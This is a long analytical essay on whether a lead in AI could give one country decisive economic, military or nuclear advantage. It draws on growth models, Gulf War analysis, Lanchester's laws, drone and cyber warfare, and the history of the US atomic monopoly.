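Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about American growth, in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. In a scenario where, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any factory, the 69 economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

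That 3.5% is hard to accept on a literal reading of the scenario, because robots that can work in any factory can also build more robots. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which growth accelerates when machines automate both production and research. The economists may have been thinking of slow adoption and regulation, which they were told to consider in the survey.

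### What the bottlenecks do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the most detailed argument for slow acceleration. Their model puts numbers on weak links by treating every task as essential. If AI did a set of tasks without limit, and those tasks now account for a share c of all costs, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task replaces another. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by 2%. If AI took over half of all paid labour, about a third of GDP, output would rise by 19% with σ at 0.3, by 50% with σ at 0.5 and by 238% with σ at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

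In the next version of the model, automation speeds up research, which produces better machines and more automation. If machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, output becomes infinite around 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

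Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give bottlenecks much less weight. In their model, growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they automated all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

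Both papers therefore allow explosive growth, and they differ mainly on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti support their view with seventy years of American data, although they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic". The data are a reasonable guide to how much one slow task holds back the rest, but a weaker guide to how fast automation could go, because no machine in those seventy years could do most mental work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

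Physical bottlenecks would limit growth however good the software becomes. After ten years of 30% growth, a country would use about nine times as much energy, even if each unit of output needed a third less energy than before. It would have to build the power stations and lines, mine the copper, find the land and get the permits. AI could design all of this quickly, and robots could eventually do much of the building, but today's factories would have to make the first few million robots. American states are already resisting new data centres, according to CFR, and skilled construction workers are scarce. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so it might find this construction easier even with worse AI models.

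### What the growth figures show so far

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment drove much of the acceleration. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) links an upward revision to the figure partly to spending on software and AI infrastructure.

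Productivity in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter, but in manufacturing it rose only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the increase over the full year at 2.1%, which is about the average since the late 1940s. So the AI boom is clearly visible in what Americans are building, but not yet in their output per hour.

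In October the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 2.3% for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, and 3.1% for the world in 2026 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The United States is growing faster than most rich countries but more slowly than the world as a whole, so its share of world output at purchasing power parity is still falling. China's official goal of doubling income per head between 2020 and 2035 requires growth of nearly 4.2% a year from now on. If China meets that goal, the United States would keep pace only if AI added almost two percentage points to American growth and nothing further to China's.

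### Could a small country do it in six months?

A forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027* told Davidson that he was too worried about copying. The forecaster argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a rival that needed months to copy a robot would end up with an obsolete one. Spies would also find less to steal once AI systems did the research and no human employees knew the secrets. On this view, even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

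Davidson answered that the copiers would also have AI, which would speed up copying as well as invention. He conceded that a six-month lead could be enormous while software was improving at a runaway pace, perhaps like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But software progress would eventually slow, and other countries would then get AI that was nearly as good. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to own more than half of the world's useful factories and machines by then.

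Israel produces about 0.5% of world output. To match the rest of the world combined in six months, it would have to double its output every 24 days, even if output elsewhere stayed constant. Ordinary concrete takes 28 days to reach its rated strength, so this would need an entirely different kind of industry. The United States, starting from a quarter of world output, would have to double every 115 days, which is much less extreme but still far faster than any economy has ever grown.

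Compute was also a problem for the critic's example. In one version, Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. The critic admitted that the United States would then catch up quickly, but still assumed that it would need another six months.

Davidson and the critic also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson thought a company like ASML could refuse a bad deal and wait six months for a rival AI developer to make a better offer. The critic thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep their most valuable data offline and in their engineers' heads.

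Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single AI company. If it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital that could double every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He would still bet against this happening. Both agree that there is more than a 5% chance that superintelligent systems would invent and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months. That chance is too large to ignore, but the estimate rests on their judgement about machines that nobody has built.

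### Who captures the gains?

A country can lead in AI while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. In Davidson's example, workers in a German factory learn from American AI how to make better robots. If one American company controls the AI, it can charge almost as much as the advice is worth, but if several compete, the price falls and the factory's owners and workers keep most of the gain. Either way, the robots are in Germany, where the government can tax the factory and the next generation of robots will probably be built.

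The critic doubted that competition would help the Germans much, because superintelligent systems could coordinate to keep prices high. In European colonies, too, much of the land and labour was local while most of the profit went abroad. But the colonial powers had armies to enforce their terms, so the comparison assumes a military advantage, and a purely economic route was supposed to work without one.

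The price the leader charges other countries for AI strongly affects the distribution of power. Suppose the leader has 25% of world output and AI raises output by the same percentage everywhere. The leader keeps its own gain and also collects a fraction of other countries' gains.

| Fraction of others' gains the leader charges | Leader's share if AI adds 20% | Leader's share if AI quadruples output |
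|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% |
| 50% | 31% | 53% |
| All | 38% | 81% |

If AI quadrupled the world's output, the leader would need to take nearly half of everyone else's gains to reach half of world output. Past innovators took far less. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

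American companies have most of the foreign market for now. A RAND study cited by CFR found that American models received 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025. But a large market share brings little income if customers can switch easily, and free Chinese models limit what American companies can charge.

Economies that supply AI hardware, such as Taiwan's, can also gain a great deal from the AI boom without training frontier models themselves. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, Kurtenbach reports. Much of their spending on data centres therefore becomes income for the countries that make the parts. The IMF found that the strongest economies in 2026 had close ties to the AI hardware supply chain and little exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's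 *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

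## How much of an AI lead would become military advantage?

A military advantage could change the distribution of power long before AI changed countries' shares of world output. Aschenbrenner's main example of such an advantage in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

### The Gulf War comparison

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had plenty of time to prepare their defences. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

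Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to speed up military progress more than tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead in superintelligence would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the technological gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal five years, and armies that consider each other equals often differ by that much.

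Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War also leaves out the time between inventing a weapon and having an army that can use it. The American army received its first M1 tanks in 1980 and had ten years before the war to buy thousands more and train their crews. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten this period, so his military argument depends partly on the same explosive growth as his economic argument.

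### Why the coalition lost so few soldiers

In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) agrees that the result of the war was extraordinary but explains it differently. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

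Better weapons alone can't explain this. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s-era tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks nearly always lost mock battles to a very experienced opposing force whose vehicles simulated older Soviet tanks.

Troop numbers don't explain the outcome either. Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in number. Biddle finds that it clearly outnumbered them overall, but not in several of the most important battles.

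Biddle argues that the new weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes. Iraq's Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where to aim, and American shells went through both the sand and the tanks. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn of the attack. Many crews had left their tanks because of weeks of bombing, and some mistook the first shells for another air raid and stayed in their shelters.

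To test the idea, Biddle used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which part of an American cavalry regiment, with 68 armoured vehicles, destroyed an Iraqi brigade in about an hour. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle, so they could rerun it with one condition changed.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
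|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly, but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning, but dig in badly | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights, Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air, Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans attack in a strung-out formation, Iraqis make both mistakes | more than 25 |

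Without their technology, the Americans would have lost 40 vehicles even to an incompetent enemy. But that technology would have given them little protection if the Iraqis had corrected both mistakes. Biddle concludes that better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but do little to change wars between equally skilled ones.

These are simulations of one battle in a flat desert, and the results depend on how well the programmers represented things like hidden tanks. But the results agree with what happened to the Marines and in the Mojave.

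If Biddle is right, an AI lead could bring an enormous military advantage against a badly trained army but only a modest one against a well-trained army. It is hard to tell which kind China has, since its army last fought a major war in 1979. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military writers concluded from the Gulf War mainly that the services needed to cooperate more closely, and paid too little attention to combat skill.

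AI might also supply some of that skill. Software could easily detect that an outpost had stopped reporting, or alert a commander that his tanks were visible from two miles away. The leader's forces would get such help first, but once the rival had its own version, it would make fewer of the mistakes the leader hoped to exploit. In the simulations, correcting one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, so a mediocre AI adviser might not keep a weak army from losing.

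Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would produce weapons much further ahead of an opponent's than any used in the 1991 Gulf War. Digging in defeats a thermal sight, but it might not defeat a sensor that nobody has invented yet. That is possible, but the Gulf War would then no longer be evidence for his argument.

### Quality against numbers

Another way to estimate what better weapons are worth is a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. Suppose A and B are the numbers of fighters on each side, and a and b measure how quickly one fighter on each side destroys enemies. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

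dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Each side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end. A force half the size of its enemy needs four times the quality to match it, because it has half as many guns firing and the enemy can concentrate its fire on half as many targets.

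The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military use AI to exploit large numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the report's examples, in which 300 excellent uncrewed jets fight 950 cheap ones. With equal numbers, the better jets would destroy nine enemies for each loss. The calculation multiplies quality by the square of the numbers, which gives the better jets a strength of 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the cheap ones 902,500 (950²), so the cheap jets win with about 300 left. The nine-to-one ratio is based on a comparison of the German Me 262 jet with the American propeller-driven Mustang.

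AI could make large fleets of combat aircraft affordable, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit or life support, and nobody has to spend years learning to fly it. The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would. The same money would buy 4.7 robotic fighters for each J-20, and under the square law the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good to compensate.

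The answer changes if the aircraft fight a series of duels. Strength is then quality multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared, so the 300 better jets win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950.

In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tried to fit Lanchester's equations to the daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes, two large battles of the Second World War. None of the basic versions fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others.

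One reason, Biddle's simulations suggest, is that Lanchester's "quality" includes everything about how the two sides fight, so nobody can look it up before a war. In the simulation that followed the real battle, the Americans destroyed 86 Iraqi vehicles. If that was the whole Iraqi force, the square law implies that American quality was 28 times Iraqi quality. In another simulation with the same vehicles, the Iraqis dug in and had warning. They lost only about 30, and the same calculation makes the two sides' quality almost exactly equal.

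Lanchester's square law is still useful for rough comparisons. If AI doubled the quality of American ships and aircraft, a rival could offset the gain with 41% more ships and aircraft under the square law, or with twice as many if the fighting consisted of one-on-one duels. China has about twice America's manufacturing capacity, so even doubling its numbers could be within its reach in a long competition.

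Burdette and colleagues also expect AI to help forces hide. Software could coordinate decoys and false radio traffic, and move troops when no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog reports that they argue a defender could overwhelm even a superintelligent opponent this way, because combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that computers can't always solve quickly. But computers often find good answers to such problems in practice, which weakens this argument. A stronger argument is that even a superintelligent opponent can't analyse information it doesn't have.

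### Which military innovations spread

How long a military advantage lasts depends on how easily others can copy it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, uses his theory of adoption capacity to explain that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganise. Civilian versions usually bring the cost down. Reorganising is hardest when the innovation threatens the officers who run a service or the service's idea of its main job.

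Britain got little military advantage from inventing the aircraft carrier in 1918, because its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields and transformed naval warfare. This gave them an advantage few others could copy, because carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and by 2018 China had been working on it for twenty years and was only beginning to do it well.

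The theory gives two possible outcomes for AI. If armed forces can mostly use civilian AI, it will spread quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If the most important systems, such as software that directs a whole battle, have no civilian equivalent, they will be harder to copy. The leading military powers would then increase their lead over everyone else, though one of them could still overtake another.

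Events since 2018 suggest that some parts of military AI may spread quickly and others slowly. Armed forces now use general-purpose models from civilian companies, and the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the leading ones. But before a model is useful in battle, armed forces must connect it to sensors and weapons, give it secret data, and protect it from jamming and deception, and this work is harder to copy than the model.

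Horowitz also explains why the leader might fail to use its own inventions. Software that sorts drone video is easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career, but drones that could replace fighter pilots are harder to adopt. The US Navy had a working prototype of a stealthy drone that could take off from and land on carriers, but chose to buy a drone that refuels crewed jets instead.

### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

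Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the growing complexity of weapons makes it harder for other countries to catch up with the leader. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighters, even though it could study them and steal data about them.

In a complex weapon, a tiny fault in one part can make the whole weapon fail. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of an engine with a 0.1% chance of failing, which is far too high for a single-engine fighter. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli make a similar point about software. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code, the roughly eight million lines in an F-35 would contain about 47,000. A spy who steals the plans doesn't get the experience that engineers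 gained by finding and fixing such problems.

Horowitz considers stealth aircraft an exception, because few military technologies in recent centuries have been so hard to copy. China has also made progress since the article appeared. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about eleven years after the American F-22, and now flies with Chinese engines. Even so, eleven years is a far longer lead than anyone has had in AI models.

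AI could make a leader's military technology easier to copy. A thief who copies a model's weights has a working model, whereas a thief who steals plans for a jet engine still has to learn how to build it. Gilli and Gilli think that finding faults is the work an imitator can least easily skip. AI that finds faults in software would help with this work but couldn't do all of it, because some faults appear only when an engine runs for thousands of hours.

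### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, think AI will affect armed forces more as electricity did than as a new weapon would. They apply Ding's economic theory, in which wide adoption matters more than invention, and call the result a "general-purpose military transformation". It has three features:

- The technology improves many parts of an armed force, including ones that nobody predicted.
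- It makes factories more productive, so the country can produce more weapons.
- The largest effects come only after decades.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio, and instruments that helped ships aim their guns, rather than the death rays people expected in the 1890s. It also helped American factories build more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

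The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would reduce their authority on their own ships. Skilled people were also scarce. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while private industry paid about $100 for similar skills.

Ding and Dafoe expect the countries with the strongest civilian industry in a technology to gain the most military advantage from it. Britain had a large electrical industry and used radio and electrical gun control effectively in the First World War. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, but it had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian orders and captured about 100,000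 men.

Russia may have lagged behind Britain simply because it was poor and badly run. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed a small group of specialists but not a large electrical industry. Russia came much closer to Britain there. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's best class sank eight. The check is sensible, but it covers only one pair of countries, and the number of ships a submarine sinks depends a lot on how many pass by.

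Horowitz suggests that civilian AI could narrow the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning a technology is different from using it throughout an army, as Russia's experience with radio shows. Their evidence about adoption is stronger, but they don't establish that the United States would gain more than China, since it is unclear which industrial base will matter most. American software companies would be a great advantage if military AI mainly improves planning and intelligence, while Chinese factories would matter more if it mainly means drones.

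Their forecast is also uncertain. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until the 2050s. AI could spread faster, because militaries can send new software to thousands of computers overnight, whereas they had to install electricity in every ship and fort. Decades still seem plausible for the changes that require new equipment and a different kind of officer.

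### AI in Ukraine and Iran

Two recent wars provide better evidence about speed. Each side in the Ukraine war makes millions of drones and other uncrewed machines a year (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Most are small drones that a pilot steers using an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the pilot's radio link, so engineers have added AI that keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen.

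A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. A 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes were still imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army without AI-assisted navigation would need about five times as many drones to get the same number to their targets.

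That is a large advantage from a cheap piece of AI, but it is hard to keep. Drones on both sides carry the same Nvidia processors, which Russia gets through unofficial suppliers. The two armies also copy each other's simpler ideas. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed, which gave many units a solution to jamming without AI. Ukraine had many of its own within about a year. This is only one example, and nobody seems to have measured systematically how long such copying usually takes.

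Steckler reports that all these machines still need at least one human pilot. The best image-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, remain immature. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian drone company called their progress "overstated".

In the war with Iran, the United States used AI mainly to find and select targets. An American official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude, a civilian model, to the existing system had raised it to 5,000.

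Yet the United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. It could process about fifteen times as many targets as it hit, so something other than analysis limited the campaign, perhaps aircraft, bombs or the supply of targets worth hitting. Steckler says the bombing did not bring strategic success. In Dahl's terms, AI increased the United States' ability to strike Iran far more than its ability to get Iran to do what Washington wanted.

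Steckler, a former army aviation officer, names eight obstacles to wider use of AI in the American military, including missing data, cautious officers, testing, politics and weak industry. He illustrates the military's slowness with the US Army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace. He expects a major war to remove many of these obstacles, but not the shortage of factories. Mass-producing drones in the United States would also require substitutes for Chinese parts, and none exist yet.

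The Chinese military has its own obstacles, but outsiders know less about them. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) finds that nobody can accurately measure how far the Chinese military has integrated AI. Estimates of an American lead in military AI are therefore based mostly on the American lead in AI models.

### Cyber attack and defence

A government can use a better hacking model as soon as it has one, without building any weapons. American models lead in hacking, but British testers put the best Chinese open-weight models only four to seven months behind.

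Those months could still be valuable. The leading country can use its model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before rivals have anything as good. Its intelligence agencies can also search for weaknesses in foreign systems and keep what they find secret. A few months later the rival gets a similar model and can attack whatever the leader hasn't fixed, including old power stations and weapons whose software is difficult to update. To keep its advantage, the leader has to repair its systems faster than its rival catches up, which again depends on the work of thousands of ordinary organisations.

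In the long run, AI may help cyber defenders more than attackers. Burdette and colleagues expect it to write software with fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. But most of the world's software is already written, so attackers may benefit first. Burdette and colleagues also warn that an AI system guarding a network becomes a target, and that an attacker who takes it over could get access to everything.

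Cyber attacks tend to cause disruption for hours or days, so they are most useful to a state whose troops or missiles are ready to exploit the disruption. Even then, a successful attack doesn't necessarily win the war. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, but Ukraine switched to other links and held Kyiv.

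Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces. Attacks on many separate networks, including some with no connection to the internet, would have to work at the same time. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real systems without risking discovery. Superintelligence might manage it, but the success of today's models at attacking a web browser in tests is little evidence that it could.

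### What could change within months

The table gives rough estimates of how soon a capable military could put AI to use in different tasks, judging from these cases.

| Task | Time needed | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in software | Days to weeks | Access to the target |
| Analysing intelligence and selecting targets | Weeks to months | Good data, and staff who check the results |
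| Planning supplies and repairs | Months | Poor records |
| Better guidance for existing drones | Months | Jamming, and tests in real conditions |
| New uncrewed aircraft and ships | Several years | Testing and factories |
| Forces organised around large swarms | Ten years or more | Training, tactics and careers |

A six-month lead in models could be important in the first four rows, but it is a small part of the time needed in the last two. Even a fast project takes longer than that. The US Air Force chose two companies to build uncrewed fighters in April 2024, and the first prototype flew sixteen months later. AI can speed up the design and find errors in the software, but the aircraft still needs flight tests, and a factory still has to build hundreds.

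A country with a short AI lead would enter a war with mostly the same ships, aircraft and missiles as before, but would use them with better information and planning. That could decide a short war, especially against an opponent who made as many mistakes as the Iraqis did. In a longer war, the rival would have time to copy the software, and the number of drones and missiles each side could build would matter more.

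A lead of several years in superintelligence might be long enough for the leader to design new weapons, build them in automated factories and train forces to use them. Its rival would see at least some of this happening and, if it had nuclear weapons, could threaten to use them before the new forces were ready.

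## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and let their owner retaliate. Countries build one by making their weapons hard to find or destroy. Submarines hide in the ocean, trucks carry missiles along forest roads, and concrete silos can withstand almost anything except a very close hit. The United States and Russia have large second-strike forces, and China is enlarging its own.

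An AI leader seeking a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed country would have to destroy or block nearly all of that country's nuclear weapons, or make its government give in while it could still destroy the leader's cities.

### What nuclear weapons protect

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Stanford political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak country from a much stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it can't invade safely, and its superiority hasn't made the Kim family give up its nuclear weapons.

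Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

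Nuclear weapons best protect a government's survival and core territory. They protect smaller interests, such as a fishing ground, much less well, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over them. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory, sometimes even from a nuclear power.

### The American monopoly

From July 1945 until 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a technological lead that no country has in AI. But it had few bombs for most of that time, according to figures from the Department of Energy (1993).

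| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |

US military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but the stockpile didn't pass that number until two years after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. In 1947 the armed forces didn't have enough trained teams to assemble even the few bombs that existed, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Only 22 bombers could carry them, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled the bombs, as Battle describes in a history of the early bomber force.

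The American atomic monopoly won few concessions from the Soviet Union. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked his American counterpart whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and then conceded almost nothing. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though the ones it sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

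The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence that he sent one.

These events are only weak evidence that nuclear blackmail fails, because the United States hardly tried it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* (2017) lists the failed military threats by nuclear states between 1945 and 2001, and the first American one dates from 1964. American leaders had few bombs and a war-weary public, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe if war broke out. The leader in superintelligence might have fewer reasons to hold back, especially if it could disarm a rival without killing millions of people.

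The American nuclear monopoly may also have restrained Stalin. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, concludes that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. If so, the monopoly had helped to prevent such a war, even though it couldn't get Soviet troops out of Poland.

### The first Soviet bomb came early

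American officials also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates.

| Date of estimate | When analysts expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

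The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days after the last of these. Burr reports that on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts produced another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known rich ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. But Soviet miners were already digging up poorer ore in the Urals, which was good enough. The analysts trusted the surveys over a January 1947 report from a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany. The source said the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium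 was making uranium metal, and it was enough for perhaps 60 tons of uranium a month.

The analysts had also based their timetable on the American project. Steury points out that this made no allowance for spying, German scientists, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. According to Burr, spying alone saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The historian Michael Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more secret information often made worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. Unlike most of the physicists, Groves knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He was right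 that industry would be the hard part, but he underestimated how much Stalin would take from a hungry population to get a bomb.

Estimates of how long chip controls can hold back Chinese AI could be wrong in the same way if they assume that China must use the same methods and resources as the United States.

### Do nuclear states win more threats?

Sechser and Fuhrmann test this more broadly, using a dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state didn't have to use force.

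| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without them | 32% |
| Nuclear states threatening non-nuclear ones | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

The nuclear states' lower success rate doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allow for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other differences, the estimated rates are 29% for nuclear states and 41% for other states, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But they also find no sign that nuclear weapons help. They argue that threats usually aim to get something, such as territory or hostages, that a nuclear weapon can't seize. Using one would also do the attacker far more harm than most of these gains are worth. For example, Britain's nuclear weapons didn't get Argentina out of the Falkland Islands in 1982.

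The main criticism is that success rates don't measure bargaining power. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each group gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but if a failed threat yields nothing, the strong states get 45% on average and the weak ones 15%.

Sechser and Fuhrmann anticipated part of this objection. They found that 51% of nuclear states' demands were over territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands, so nuclear states weren't simply making harder demands. These categories are too broad to settle the matter, though, because a demand for a border post and a demand for a province both count as territory. Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads won more often. But many of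 those crises involved no demand backed by a threat, so they are a poor test of whether threats work.

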